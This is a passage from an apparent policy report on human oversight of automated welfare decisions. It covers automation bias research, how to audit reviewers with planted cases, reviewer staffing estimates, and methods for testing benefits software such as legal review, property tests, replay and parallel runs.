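Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept a wrong result despite evidence against it, while algorithm aversion can lead them to reject a correct result because a machine produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes users who act on a system's wrong advice and users who overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it. In a benefits office, automation bias might lead a reviewer to approve a false debt, or to never open the file of someone the computer has underpaid.

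### Experiments with wrong advice

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to check a mark that was deliberately wrong. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some exercises deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and the others deserved 2, so it was too generous. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

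When the original mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given the original, and about 1.6 points if they believed an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added an estimated 0.3 points, or 22 per cent, to the error. When the original mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The result for harsh marks is worrying for welfare because a harsh mark is the closest this experiment comes to an adverse benefit decision.

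The remaining errors were also worryingly large. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points out, and the average teacher was 1.4 to 1.9 points out, even though the list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out. But this was an online survey about a single exercise. It involved no real pupil, and the reward for finishing it was a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers may take more care over their own classes.

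The second experiment comes from the courts. In the United States, a court can rule for a debt collector by default if the person it is suing doesn't reply, as happens in most such cases in Los Angeles. Court staff are then often the only people who check the claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training in this work and then 12 real cases each. One group worked alone, while the other saw a language model's recommendation on each legal requirement, with links to the supporting passages in the case file.

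The students who saw the model's recommendations judged about 94 per cent of the requirements correctly, compared with 88 per cent for those who didn't, and took about a quarter less time. They accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the model's mistakes. The result is less certain for the worst cases, because only 11 of the cases the students reviewed had a defect serious enough to rule out a judgment. Based on the percentages, the assisted students appear to have rejected nine of these and the unassisted students eight.

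An earlier test, on real decisions, happened by accident. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the staff who decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. The county later discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the underlying data, so staff had sometimes seen wrong scores. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff had often overridden these scores. Many of the errors were small, but staff could compare the score with details from the telephone call.

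For *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three experiments on whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's, and found no evidence that they do. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, they found what they call selective adherence, meaning that people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

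Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If they are right, this alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

Selective adherence could be hard to spot in a benefits office. Suppose a computer makes 100 false fraud flags against each of two groups, and reviewers catch 80 in one group and 40 in the other. An office that tracked only the overall catch rate, 60 per cent, would not see that the second group was left with three times as many false accusations as the first.

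### Why the results differ

Researchers measure automation bias in different ways. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human advisers. A reviewer who believed all wrong advice, whether it came from an algorithm or a person, would therefore show no automation bias in their experiments, but would still fail to catch a claimant's false debt.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the American public followed an AI system's wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials, compared with 3.9 per cent for cadets at the West Point military academy. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The cadets did not seem any more willing than the public to accept correct advice.

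A low percentage can also understate how often people give in to wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25 per cent, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. If the advice had been wrong in 140 of them, for example, the experts would have switched to the wrong answer in more than a quarter of those cases. They also used the advice to correct 29 of their own mistakes, so overall they made nine more mistakes with the advice than without it.

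Who the participants are probably matters more than any of this. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine hired people on an online platform where workers earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work. This is encouraging for welfare, because caseworkers are also experts doing their own work, but a caseworker with a weekly target may have the same reason to hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

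Reviewers also do better when they have evidence the machine lacks. Staff in Allegheny County had the telephone call, and the law students could read the passage behind each recommendation. But having the answers in front of them was not enough for the Greek teachers, because reviewers also need a reason to use the evidence.

### Could a human check make things worse?

Human review can do harm even when it catches some mistakes, if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. Green (2022) makes this argument against policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He surveyed 41 such policies and, according to Dedyaev's summary, found that oversight often fails to give people meaningful control.

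Suppose critics warn that an algorithm will make harmful mistakes, and the government promises that an official will check every result. The promise settles the argument, and the agency adopts the algorithm. But the official has too little time or information to catch the mistakes, so the agency issues the same results with a person's approval. When the harm is discovered, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the official.

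Robodebt partly fits this pattern. In 2017 the minister added a manual step to the scheme. Nobody can say how much this helped the scheme survive, but it gave the government a change to cite while the method stayed the same.

Green would replace this kind of promise with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. It could then adopt the system only after democratic review and approval.

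One reply is that algorithms and people can do better together. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which child protection workers decided which reports to investigate. When workers had access to an algorithm, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21 per cent. The workers' notes suggest that the algorithm led them to pay attention to other information. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers using the algorithm would also do better than the algorithm alone.

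*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a similar trial in Northampton County, with 4,752 reports about children. Supervisors who saw a risk score provided more services and foster care to the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

These are good results, but they don't directly answer Green, because the trials tested whether an algorithm helps people who are making a decision themselves. A benefits reviewer often has the different task of finding what is wrong with a decision that a computer has already made.

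Results also vary between workplaces. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, noticed very high and very low ones, and were unlikely to change their decisions to match any score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and took no account of its present circumstances. These caseworkers did not trust the scores blindly, but a caseworker can also use "context" to excuse a bad decision.

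Earlier research attributed poor oversight mainly to the limits of human thinking. In *How Context Matters*, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska examines how the setting affects frontline welfare staff's ability to supervise automated decisions. If the setting causes much of the failure, an agency can fix some of it by changing workloads, rules or screens.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, set out what such changes would involve for American benefits agencies. De Liban is the lawyer from the Arkansas home care dispute. They want agencies to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate, and then to give reviewers training, money, and the time and support to overturn its decisions. They admit that research doesn't yet show what the training should contain. They also write that human oversight improves results, citing Green's article, although Green doubts that it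 usually does.

Green is right to criticize policies that require a human check without evidence that it works. But his argument doesn't show that an agency should remove the check, because automated decisions would then take effect with nobody looking at them. His second stage, democratic approval, protects people only if the agency tells the truth about its system. Ministers approved Robodebt on the basis of a Cabinet proposal that falsely described the method as unchanged.

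*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) reports that judges interviewed in four large American criminal courts used risk scores strategically to handle competing pressures. Officials and scores can lend each other legitimacy. An auditor therefore can't assume that a reviewer who agrees with the machine was persuaded by it.

### What a reviewer needs to stop a false debt

Suppose the computer sends a reviewer the false debt of $5,525 from the Robodebt example, in which the person worked for half the year and claimed benefit only afterwards. The screen shows the year's pay, the fortnightly average, the benefit received and the debt. The reviewer checks the arithmetic and finds it correct.

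To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs to see the employer's original record. That record gives only the financial year, not the dates of work, which should prompt the reviewer to ask whether the person worked all year. An auditor can open some cases on a reviewer's screen and see whether the record is there. The auditor can also use the computer's access log to see how often reviewers opened the record before approving a debt.

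The machine's explanation of its decision is a poor substitute for evidence the reviewer can check. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of an AI model's reasoning made people rely too much on wrong recommendations, while evidence they could check reduced this overreliance. For example, "Your income was above the limit" only restates the computer's conclusion, but a link to the pay record would let the reviewer see that it is undated and question the decision.

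The reviewer cannot tell from the record when the person worked, so they must be able to contact the claimant or the employer. One phone call might be enough. An auditor can count the calls and letters in a sample of cases, check whether the staff instructions allow this contact, and phone some of the claimants to ask whether anyone spoke to them.

A reviewer who learns that the job ended in December may still approve the debt if they think the law uses yearly income, when it actually assesses each fortnight separately. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* lists the necessary expertise among its requirements for operators of these systems.

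An auditor can test whether officials know the law by giving them short written cases in which the software and the law lead to different results. A lawyer who did not work on the software should write the cases. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, officials could have followed their instructions perfectly without knowing that the law had changed to let them choose not to cancel someone's payment.

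All of this takes time. Legal staff in Los Angeles spend an average of four minutes on a case file of about 55 pages, while the research assistants who applied the full guidelines for Worledge and colleagues took 14.1 minutes. Time pressure may make mistakes larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the medical experts changed correct judgements to wrong ones about 7 per cent of the time with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

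An auditor can calculate the average time reviewers spend on a case, but should also look for large numbers of approvals that took only a few seconds, because a few careful reviews can raise the average enough to hide many careless ones. The auditor should also read the business case for the system. If the promised savings assume two minutes a case, the agency will find it hard to give reviewers twenty minutes. A commentary in Tech Policy Press warns that systems introduced to save time can make officials more likely to defer to them.

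The reviewer must also have the power to reduce the debt to zero, and must not be penalized for using it. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention partly by the authority to change the output. Reviewers who have this authority on paper may rarely use it if approving a debt takes one click and rejecting it takes a two-page form and a manager's signature. An auditor can compare the steps each choice requires, read the staff targets, check how managers rate the reviewers who overrule the machine most often, and interview reviewers in private.

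Reviewers should also record their reasons, including when they agree with the computer. Each reason should be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "Employer confirmed by telephone that the person worked from July to June" rather than "Debt approved". The auditor can look for the same sentence copied into hundreds of files, and can give another officer the evidence and the written reason to see whether they reach the same result. Written reasons also help the agency find faults in the system. If thirty reviewers in one week write that a job ended before the claim began, the agency has a problem with averaging.

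Review doesn't help claimants much if the agency is already taking money from their payments, so it has to come before the decision takes effect. The computer normally records when each happened, and an auditor can compare the two times for every case. The auditor should also check when the claimant had a chance to answer. HMRC said its staff made every decision to suspend child benefit, but they did so before asking the families anything.

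### Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes

Agencies can easily count how often reviewers overrule the computer, and may take a low rate as a sign that the computer is accurate. But the override rate depends on the reviewers as well as the machine:

override rate = (error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of correct results × share of those wrongly overruled)

In the following examples, reviewers never overrule a correct result, and they overrule 3 per cent of all results each time.

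| Results that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Override rate | Errors left in every 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 3% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 270 |

Worledge and colleagues examined a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment filed by debt collectors in Los Angeles. The court had rejected none of them on the requirements studied, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Someone who looked only at the rejection rate might have concluded that the paperwork had no defects.

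A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations about 70 per cent of the time. Other research it covers found that only some judges did better than the algorithm. In sentencing, race was one of the factors that predicted when judges departed from the advice, with longer sentences for Black people. Reviewers need the power to overrule a machine, but their own prejudices can affect how they use it.

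A better measure uses planted cases: an auditor adds cases with a known correct result to the reviewers' normal work. The Greek experiment's design is a useful model. The auditor could take old files in which an appeal or a full investigation established the truth, change the names and dates, restore the computer's original mistake, and send them through the usual queue. The system must stop the results from affecting anyone. If reviewers are supposed to telephone claimants, someone has to answer as the claimant, or the test will penalise the most diligent reviewers.

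If the office plants 200 wrong cases in a week and reviewers catch 120, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 53 and 67 per cent. With only 50 planted cases, the range would be about 46 to 74 per cent, which is too wide to show whether a new screen or a training course has helped.

The auditor should also plant correct results, including some that look suspicious, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Pairs of cases that differ only in the claimant's name can reveal selective adherence, provided that no reviewer sees both versions. Worledge and colleagues tested their AI assistant in a similar way, replacing the names in 155 case files with names common among different racial groups and among men and women. The assistant's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

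Managers can tell staff that planted cases exist without saying which they are. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93 per cent of people warned about AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6 per cent of those not warned. A warning probably helps only a little, because the two groups gave similar estimates of how many errors there had been, and reporting an error afterwards is easier than correcting it at the time. Managers should not use the results from planted cases to punish individuals, or reviewers may start rejecting anything unusual to protect their scores.

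Auditors can plant only mistakes that they recognise, so tests with planted cases can miss others. If the auditor shares the software team's misreading of the law, everyone will agree on the wrong answer. An outside lawyer should therefore choose some of the cases. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that human control should be assessed continuously and rigorously, since oversight that does not work can leave people worse off. Reviewers are likely to catch fewer mistakes after approving several thousand correct results in a row, and a single test at launch would miss that decline.

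### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose an agency makes 20,000 automated decisions a week and wants a person to spend 20 minutes on each.

20,000 × 20 minutes = 400,000 minutes, or about 6,667 hours

If each reviewer has 30 hours a week for this work, the agency needs about 222 reviewers. An agency that automated its decisions to save on staff is unlikely to hire that many people to check them all.

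The staff would not catch every error either. If 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong, there are 1,000 errors a week. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of them would still miss 400 a week, or more than 20,000 a year, each recorded as approved by a person.

The agency could save money by allowing only four minutes a case, as in the Los Angeles court. It would then need about 44 reviewers. But if hurrying cut their catch rate to 20 per cent, 800 errors a week would get through instead of 400.

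Reviewers also create errors. If they wrongly overrule 3 per cent of the week's 19,000 correct decisions, they add 570 errors to the 400 they missed. The total is 970, almost the same as the 1,000 with no review. Three per cent is not a high rate for difficult work. The unassisted law students wrongly found a serious defect in about 18 per cent of the cases that had none.

Counting errors this way undervalues human review, because approving a false debt usually does more harm than wrongly cancelling a correct one. Review can be worthwhile even if the total number of errors barely falls, as long as it removes the errors that hurt people most.

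The 60 per cent is also only an average. Reviewers might catch nearly all typing errors, such as earnings of $530 instead of $350, but hardly any errors caused by misreading the law. If one fault causes 300 false debts every week, the agency should stop the decisions that depend on it, correct the software and reopen the old cases, rather than hire more people to look for the false debts one by one.

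### Which cases most need a person

An agency that can't review every case has to choose which ones to check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation to compare two ways of choosing cases in SNAP, the American food benefit. The first selects the cases with the highest predicted risk of error. In the second, a caseworker makes a preliminary decision, then a language model reads the documents in every file and flags specific mistakes before the agency authorises payment.

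The flags could save time because a reviewer who knows what to look for doesn't have to search the whole file. They also cover cases that a risk ranking would put near the bottom. But the simulation assumes that the model can detect errors from only some causes, such as data-entry mistakes, and that it misses some of these errors and raises false alarms. Reviewers may also fail to confirm a correct flag. According to the paper, it is unclear which method would work better in practice.

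Both methods look for cases that are likely to be wrong. In an automated benefits system, the harm a mistake would do matters at least as much as its likelihood. A 2 per cent chance of wrongly stopping someone's whole income deserves more attention than a 10 per cent chance of paying them $5 too much.

If 2,000 of the 20,000 weekly decisions are adverse, reviewing each for 45 minutes, long enough to read the records and make a telephone call, would take 1,500 hours a week, or 50 reviewers. Spending 20 minutes on every decision would take more than four times as many staff. To find people it has underpaid, the agency could also spend 20 minutes on each of 200 randomly chosen decisions from the rest every week, which would take two or three more reviewers.

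If even 50 reviewers are too many, the agency should start by reviewing decisions that stop a person's main income or impose a penalty for dishonesty. It should give the same priority to decisions based on a missing reply or on indirect evidence, such as a bank deposit or an unused return flight, and to decisions that legally depend on whether someone had a good reason. In all of these cases, a reviewer can find out facts that are missing from the computer's records.

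A human reviewer adds less when a case can be decided from the record alone, as when one benefit ends because another has begun. Reviewing a random sample of these decisions may be enough, provided claimants get notice and can object before the money stops.

If the agency runs out of reviewers, it should not let the remaining adverse decisions take effect automatically. It can hold them in a queue and keep paying people until someone has looked at their cases. This costs money, but managers will see from a growing queue that the system is producing more adverse decisions than their staff can check.

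## How can a benefits system be tested before it affects anyone?

A software test runs a case through a system and compares the result with the right answer. For the invented $500 benefit, a tester can enter earnings of $350 and expect a payment of $400. If a test exposes a fault before launch, programmers can correct it once, so reviewers don't have to catch it in every case it affects.

Discovering errors late can be very expensive. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) gives the example of Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system. Phoenix caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants and led to $2.2 billion in unplanned spending, although the government had expected it to save $70 million a year.

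The hard part of testing is knowing the right answer, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that working out the correct result for a single taxpayer is time-consuming, expensive and error-prone. An agency can't assume its past decisions were correct. It also can't rely on answers from the specification (the written statement of what the software must do), because software that follows a mistaken specification will pass every test drawn from it.

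### Legal review of the specification

The first test needs no software. A lawyer who did not help write the specification identifies the legal provision that supports each line, then checks that each provision has a line that applies it. The second check can find exceptions that the specification left out, which a review of its existing lines would miss.

Suppose the specification includes the rule "reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150". The lawyer has to ask whether income means pay before or after tax, whether it counts when someone earns it or when they receive it, and whether it includes redundancy payments. If the answers aren't in the law, someone with the authority to interpret it should decide before a programmer does so by accident.

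*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a paper on ambiguity in Italy's electoral law, describes a case in New South Wales, Australia, where nobody settled such a question. The state's law on electronic vote counting did not make clear which transfer of votes was the "last" when several candidates won at the same count. The official specification gave one rule in its prose and a conflicting one in its outline of the code. The certified software used the defective version, and this changed the result of a council election.

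Legal review costs little because it happens before anything is built, and it can show that a whole method is unlawful. It can't find programming mistakes. It may miss a misreading of the law that everyone in the department shares, so at least one reviewer should come from outside the department.

### Worked cases and the right answer

Next, benefits lawyers and caseworkers invent test cases and work out the correct result for each by hand. Lawyers know what the rules require, and caseworkers know which situations come up, such as a student with two part-time jobs or a parent whose child turns 18 in the middle of a fortnight.

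Testers should write down each step as well as the final payment, because two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a benefit pays $500, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, but a programmer enters 40 cents and $100 instead. For earnings of $350, the software pays 500 − 0.4 × (350 − 100) = $400, which is correct. For earnings of $650, it pays $280 instead of $250. A tester who checks the earnings threshold and the reduction rate separately will find both mistakes even in the $350 case. *Law And Order* (2026) uses this approach for American tax forms, checking programs against test returns cell by cell.

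The reliability of the expected answers depends on who writes them. For *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a solicitor with more than twenty years' experience of immigration law wrote the test cases on British nationality and validated the formal version of the rules. Her expertise makes the cases more realistic, but if she had misread a provision, the same mistake could appear in both the test cases and the formal rules.

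Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied this problem using Korea's rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized. Four language models wrote programs to apply the rules. Bae checked the programs against a personal reading of the law and against the status that listed companies had reported, in 10,901 company-years of records. For three of the models, supplying the relevant legal provisions seemed to help less when the programs were checked against the companies' records than when they were checked against Bae's reading. The comparison was exploratory, and the difference came partly from how Bae set it up. But it supports the concern that a program can score well because it follows the tester's own reading of the law.

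Independent records show what people did, which is not necessarily what the law required. Australia's benefits agency apportioned income unlawfully for decades, so software that matched all the agency's past decisions would have repeated the error.

A better source of answers is independent re-decision by two experts:

1. The agency selects cases and removes the original decisions and the computer's results.
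2. Two experts decide each case separately from the evidence and the law, and write down their reasons. One of them should come from outside the agency, and ideally have experience of representing claimants.
3. If they disagree, a third expert decides, and the agency checks whether the law or the specification is ambiguous.

The experts should not discuss the rules beforehand, because agreeing in advance can hide the ambiguities that the agency needs to find. Bae cites Australian research in which legally trained people who turned the Copyright Act into code produced different versions unless they had first agreed on key terms.

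If two experts each spend 45 minutes on each of 300 cases, they need 450 hours between them. A third expert who spends an hour on each of 30 disagreements brings the total to 480 hours, or 16 weeks' work for one person at 30 hours a week. At $100 an hour, this would cost $48,000, a small part of the budget for a large benefits system. By comparison, the lowest estimate for changing Universal Credit's calculator after launch was £7.35 million.

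Two experts can still make the same mistake, especially if they learned the rules from the same manual. They can also disagree for good reasons, as the judges did over Matthew Chaplin's wages. Someone then has to choose an interpretation of the rule, and the agency should publish that choice so claimants can challenge it.

### Boundary cases

Software often goes wrong at the points where a rule changes. In the invented benefit, these points are earnings of $150, where the payment starts to fall, and $1,150, where it reaches zero. A tester tries amounts just below, at and just above each point, and then a much larger amount. If the programmer forgot to stop the payment at zero, the software will calculate a payment of minus $100 for earnings of $1,350, and might bill the recipient for $100.

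Time limits need the same testing. New Zealand's plan for yearly benefit reviews included an exception for people in hospital for more than 13 weeks. If a programmer wrote "13 weeks or more", the software would be wrong only for someone who had been there for exactly 13 weeks. A random sample of claimants might not include such a person, but a tester can make one up in a minute.

Dates on which the law changes are especially easy to miss. When Korea changed its limits on company size, a provision in the notes at the end of the amending decree let firms that had counted as small or medium-sized under the old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018. Bae found that including this provision raised the program's agreement with the companies' records from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent. Testers should therefore try claims that begin before a change in the law and end after it.

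People can test only the boundaries they have thought of, and they can't test every combination of conditions, since just twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million.

### Law written as code

Some governments and researchers write legal rules as programs that anyone can run. OpenFisca is an open-source platform for coding tax and benefit rules. Catala is a programming language for law in which each piece of code sits beside the legal text it implements, so a lawyer and a programmer can work on it together.

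Catala is useful for rules with exceptions. Suppose the free allowance is $150, but parents get $250 and students get $200, and the law doesn't specify what a student with a child should get. In an ordinary programming language, the answer may depend on which exception the programmer checked first. Catala reports an error if two exceptions apply and nobody has said which takes priority.

In *Catala* (2021), the language's developers coded the whole calculation of French family benefits in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They compared it with the OpenFisca version and found a discrepancy, which Bae attributes to a rule that OpenFisca had left out. Writing a program twice costs more, but a computer can then compare the two versions on as many cases as the agency wants. Any disagreement means that at least one version is wrong or the law is unclear, though the comparison will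 miss an error if both teams misread the law in the same way.

Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat, a tool that generates test cases for Catala programs. It runs one case and records every condition that affected the result, such as "earnings above $150" and "no children". It then reverses one condition, finds a new case that fits the changed conditions, and repeats this until it has tried every route through the program or run out of time. For French rental housing benefits, it produced 186,390 cases in about six and a half hours.

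The tool found one real conflict, which affected people who rent a single bedroom and share it with roommates. A researcher had already found this conflict by hand and reported it to the authorities, who thought it unlikely to arise and gave no ruling. The team also planted faults, such as deleted or duplicated exceptions, in 20 copies of a simpler version of the program. The tool found all 20, taking about half a second each on average.

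The tool looks for crashes, gaps and contradictions, but it can't detect a clear rule that misstates the law. To catch that kind of error, someone would have to supply the right payment for each generated case, which would take about 46,600 hours at 15 minutes a case. Some of the generated households can't exist, such as ones that combine an overseas territory with the wrong housing zone.

New Zealand started a programme for writing law this way in 2018. Also in 2018, Denmark began requiring new legislation to be suitable for digital administration. The French tax administration has used Catala for parts of its tax law. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that most such work is still at the pilot stage.

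### Property tests

A property test avoids some of the difficulty of finding the right answer by checking a statement that should hold for every claimant. For the invented benefit, the statements could include these:

- The payment is never less than zero or more than $500.
- Higher earnings never lead to a higher payment.
- An extra dollar of earnings never reduces the payment by more than 50 cents.
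- Splitting the same wage between two employers does not change the payment.

To test the last property, a computer generates one claimant who earns $350 from one employer and another who earns $200 and $150 from two. It runs both through the system and compares the payments. If the system mistakenly applies the $150 allowance to each job, it pays the first claimant $400 and the second $475. The difference reveals the error, even if no one has separately calculated the correct payment of $400. The computer can repeat the comparison with thousands of other wages.

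In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) worked with tax experts to write 16 properties that OpenTaxSolver, a free American tax program, should satisfy. They found no failures in the 2018 and 2019 versions, but the 2020 version failed on seven properties and the 2021 version on six. For example, the 2020 version allowed married couples filing jointly to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, even when their income was above that year's limit of $56,844. This error occurred in all of the roughly 18,000 cases the researchers generated.

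The 2020 version also wrongly gave the credit to married people who filed separately. The law changed the next year to let them claim it, so the 2021 version passed that test although nobody had corrected the software. An agency should therefore update its properties and rerun the tests whenever the law or the software changes. This takes much less work than asking experts to decide a new set of cases.

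Faulty software can pass tests that check only weak properties. A program that paid everyone $500 would satisfy all four statements about the invented benefit. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from income tax. A single American with a taxable income of $20,000 should pay 10 per cent on the first $11,600 and 12 per cent on the rest, a total of $2,168. A faulty program that charged 12 per cent on everything would produce a bill of $2,400, but would still pass a test of whether people with higher incomes pay more tax.

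Testers therefore check how quickly the payment changes as earnings rise. For the invented benefit, the payment should stay the same as earnings rise from $0 to $150, fall by $5 for every extra $10 up to $1,150, and then stay at zero. A program that pays everyone $500 fails this test, as does one that sets the earnings allowance at anything other than $150.

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues also used language models to write the tax programs and the tests. On the hardest task, the worst program from their team of small models passed 45 per cent of the checks, compared with 9 to 15 per cent for larger models working alone. A pass rate of 45 per cent is far too low for a benefits system, though the models date from 2024 and newer ones may do much better.

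A property can itself be wrong. "Higher earnings never lead to a higher payment" is true of the invented benefit but not of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which at first rises with earnings. A lawyer should check the properties as carefully as the specification.

### Replay tests

In a replay test, the agency runs the new system on past cases whose correct outcome it knows. Because real files are messier than invented cases, this can reveal problems with missing dates, duplicate employers and earnings typed into the wrong box.

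Appeals are an obvious source of test cases. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses records of disputed decisions about CalFresh, California's food benefit, to check decisions against coded rules. The records contain the agency's reasons, the claimant's objections and the final ruling. An adjudicator has examined each dispute, so the answers should be fairly reliable, but the records leave out people who were wrongly refused and never appealed. The agency should add a random sample of ordinary cases and have two experts work out the answers.

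The agency must also give the system only the information it would have had on the day of the decision. In *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) describe building a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that seemed to predict homelessness well from whether someone's age was missing from the records. They discovered that the county had filled in some people's ages when they used its services later, so the model was using information recorded after the date of the prediction.

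The same thing can happen with fixed rules. Suppose an officer added someone's exact employment dates to the file during an appeal. A replay that includes those dates might produce the correct payment, although the new system would normally have only a yearly total.

A replay of past cases can also show how many people would lose money, and which groups they belong to, before anyone knows whether the losses are correct. Kevin De Liban told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that Arkansas had not projected the size of its home care cuts. But past cases can't show how the system will handle a new rule or a kind of claim the agency has never received.

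### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the software gives the wrong result in a share p of all cases. The chance that n randomly chosen cases will contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. If experts check n cases and find no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about

3 ÷ n

After 300 test cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, a benefit with 1,000,000 claimants would pay 10,000 of them the wrong amount.

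An agency can also decide in advance what size of fault it wants to detect. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault with rate p, it needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of cases with the fault | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

General samples often miss faults that affect small groups. Suppose 2 per cent of claimants live in residential care, and the software gets 10 per cent of their payments wrong. The fault affects 0.2 per cent of all claimants, so the agency needs about 1,497 random cases to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it. A random sample of 299 would have a 45 per cent chance of including an affected case. If the agency samples only people in residential care, it needs 29 cases to be 95 per cent sure. It could check 20 groups in this way with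 580 cases.

The calculation assumes that the experts recognise every error. If they notice only 80 per cent of them, finding a fault that affects 1 per cent of cases requires a sample of 373 instead of 299. If the software applies the law wrongly and the experts make the same mistake, they will miss the error however many cases they check. After programmers correct a fault, the agency needs a new sample, because the correction may have introduced another fault.

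Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues require 90 passes in a row, rather than the 59 required by the formula above, before they accept that at least 95 per cent of similar generated cases would pass. However, generated cases are not a random sample of real people, so an agency cannot work out from even 30,000 passes how many of its claimants will get the wrong payment.

### Parallel runs

In a parallel run, also called shadow mode, the new system processes live cases but its results do not take effect. The old system or staff still determine what people receive. The agency can compare the two sets of results on current data, with its delays and gaps.

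Suppose the two systems process 20,000 claims and disagree about 600. Experts should check many of those 600, since either system could be wrong. They should also check some of the 19,400 claims on which the systems agree, because both may contain the same mistake. If they check 300 of these and find no errors, as many as 194 of the 19,400 could still be wrong.

Vajiac and colleagues ran their homelessness model this way. Allegheny County helps tenants facing eviction pay their rent, but they have to apply and then wait their turn. The researchers wanted to find people at high risk who might never apply. On 1 September 2022, they used the model to list the 100 tenants with the highest predicted risk of needing homelessness services within a year, while the county continued to allocate help as before.

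By the end of August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used those services. The researchers had expected 20 from tests on past data, and would have expected about two from choosing tenants at random. Of the 22, 17 had neither asked for help nor received any rental assistance, so the existing process had missed them.

The run gives good evidence that the model works on new data, although a single list of 100 people leaves a wide margin of error, from about 15 to 31 per cent. It can't show that paying those 17 people's rent would have kept them housed. The researchers planned a randomised trial to test this, but were uncomfortable withholding money from eligible tenants who had asked for it.

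Waiting also had a drawback, because the county might have been able to help some of the 17. With a system that stops payments, nobody loses income while its decisions have no effect, so a long parallel run is easier to justify for adverse decisions than for offers of help.

The length of the run also matters, because a month in summer will not include Easter paydays or the end of the tax year. A parallel run can't show whether claimants would understand the new system's letters, because they never receive them.

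### Trials with claimants and staff

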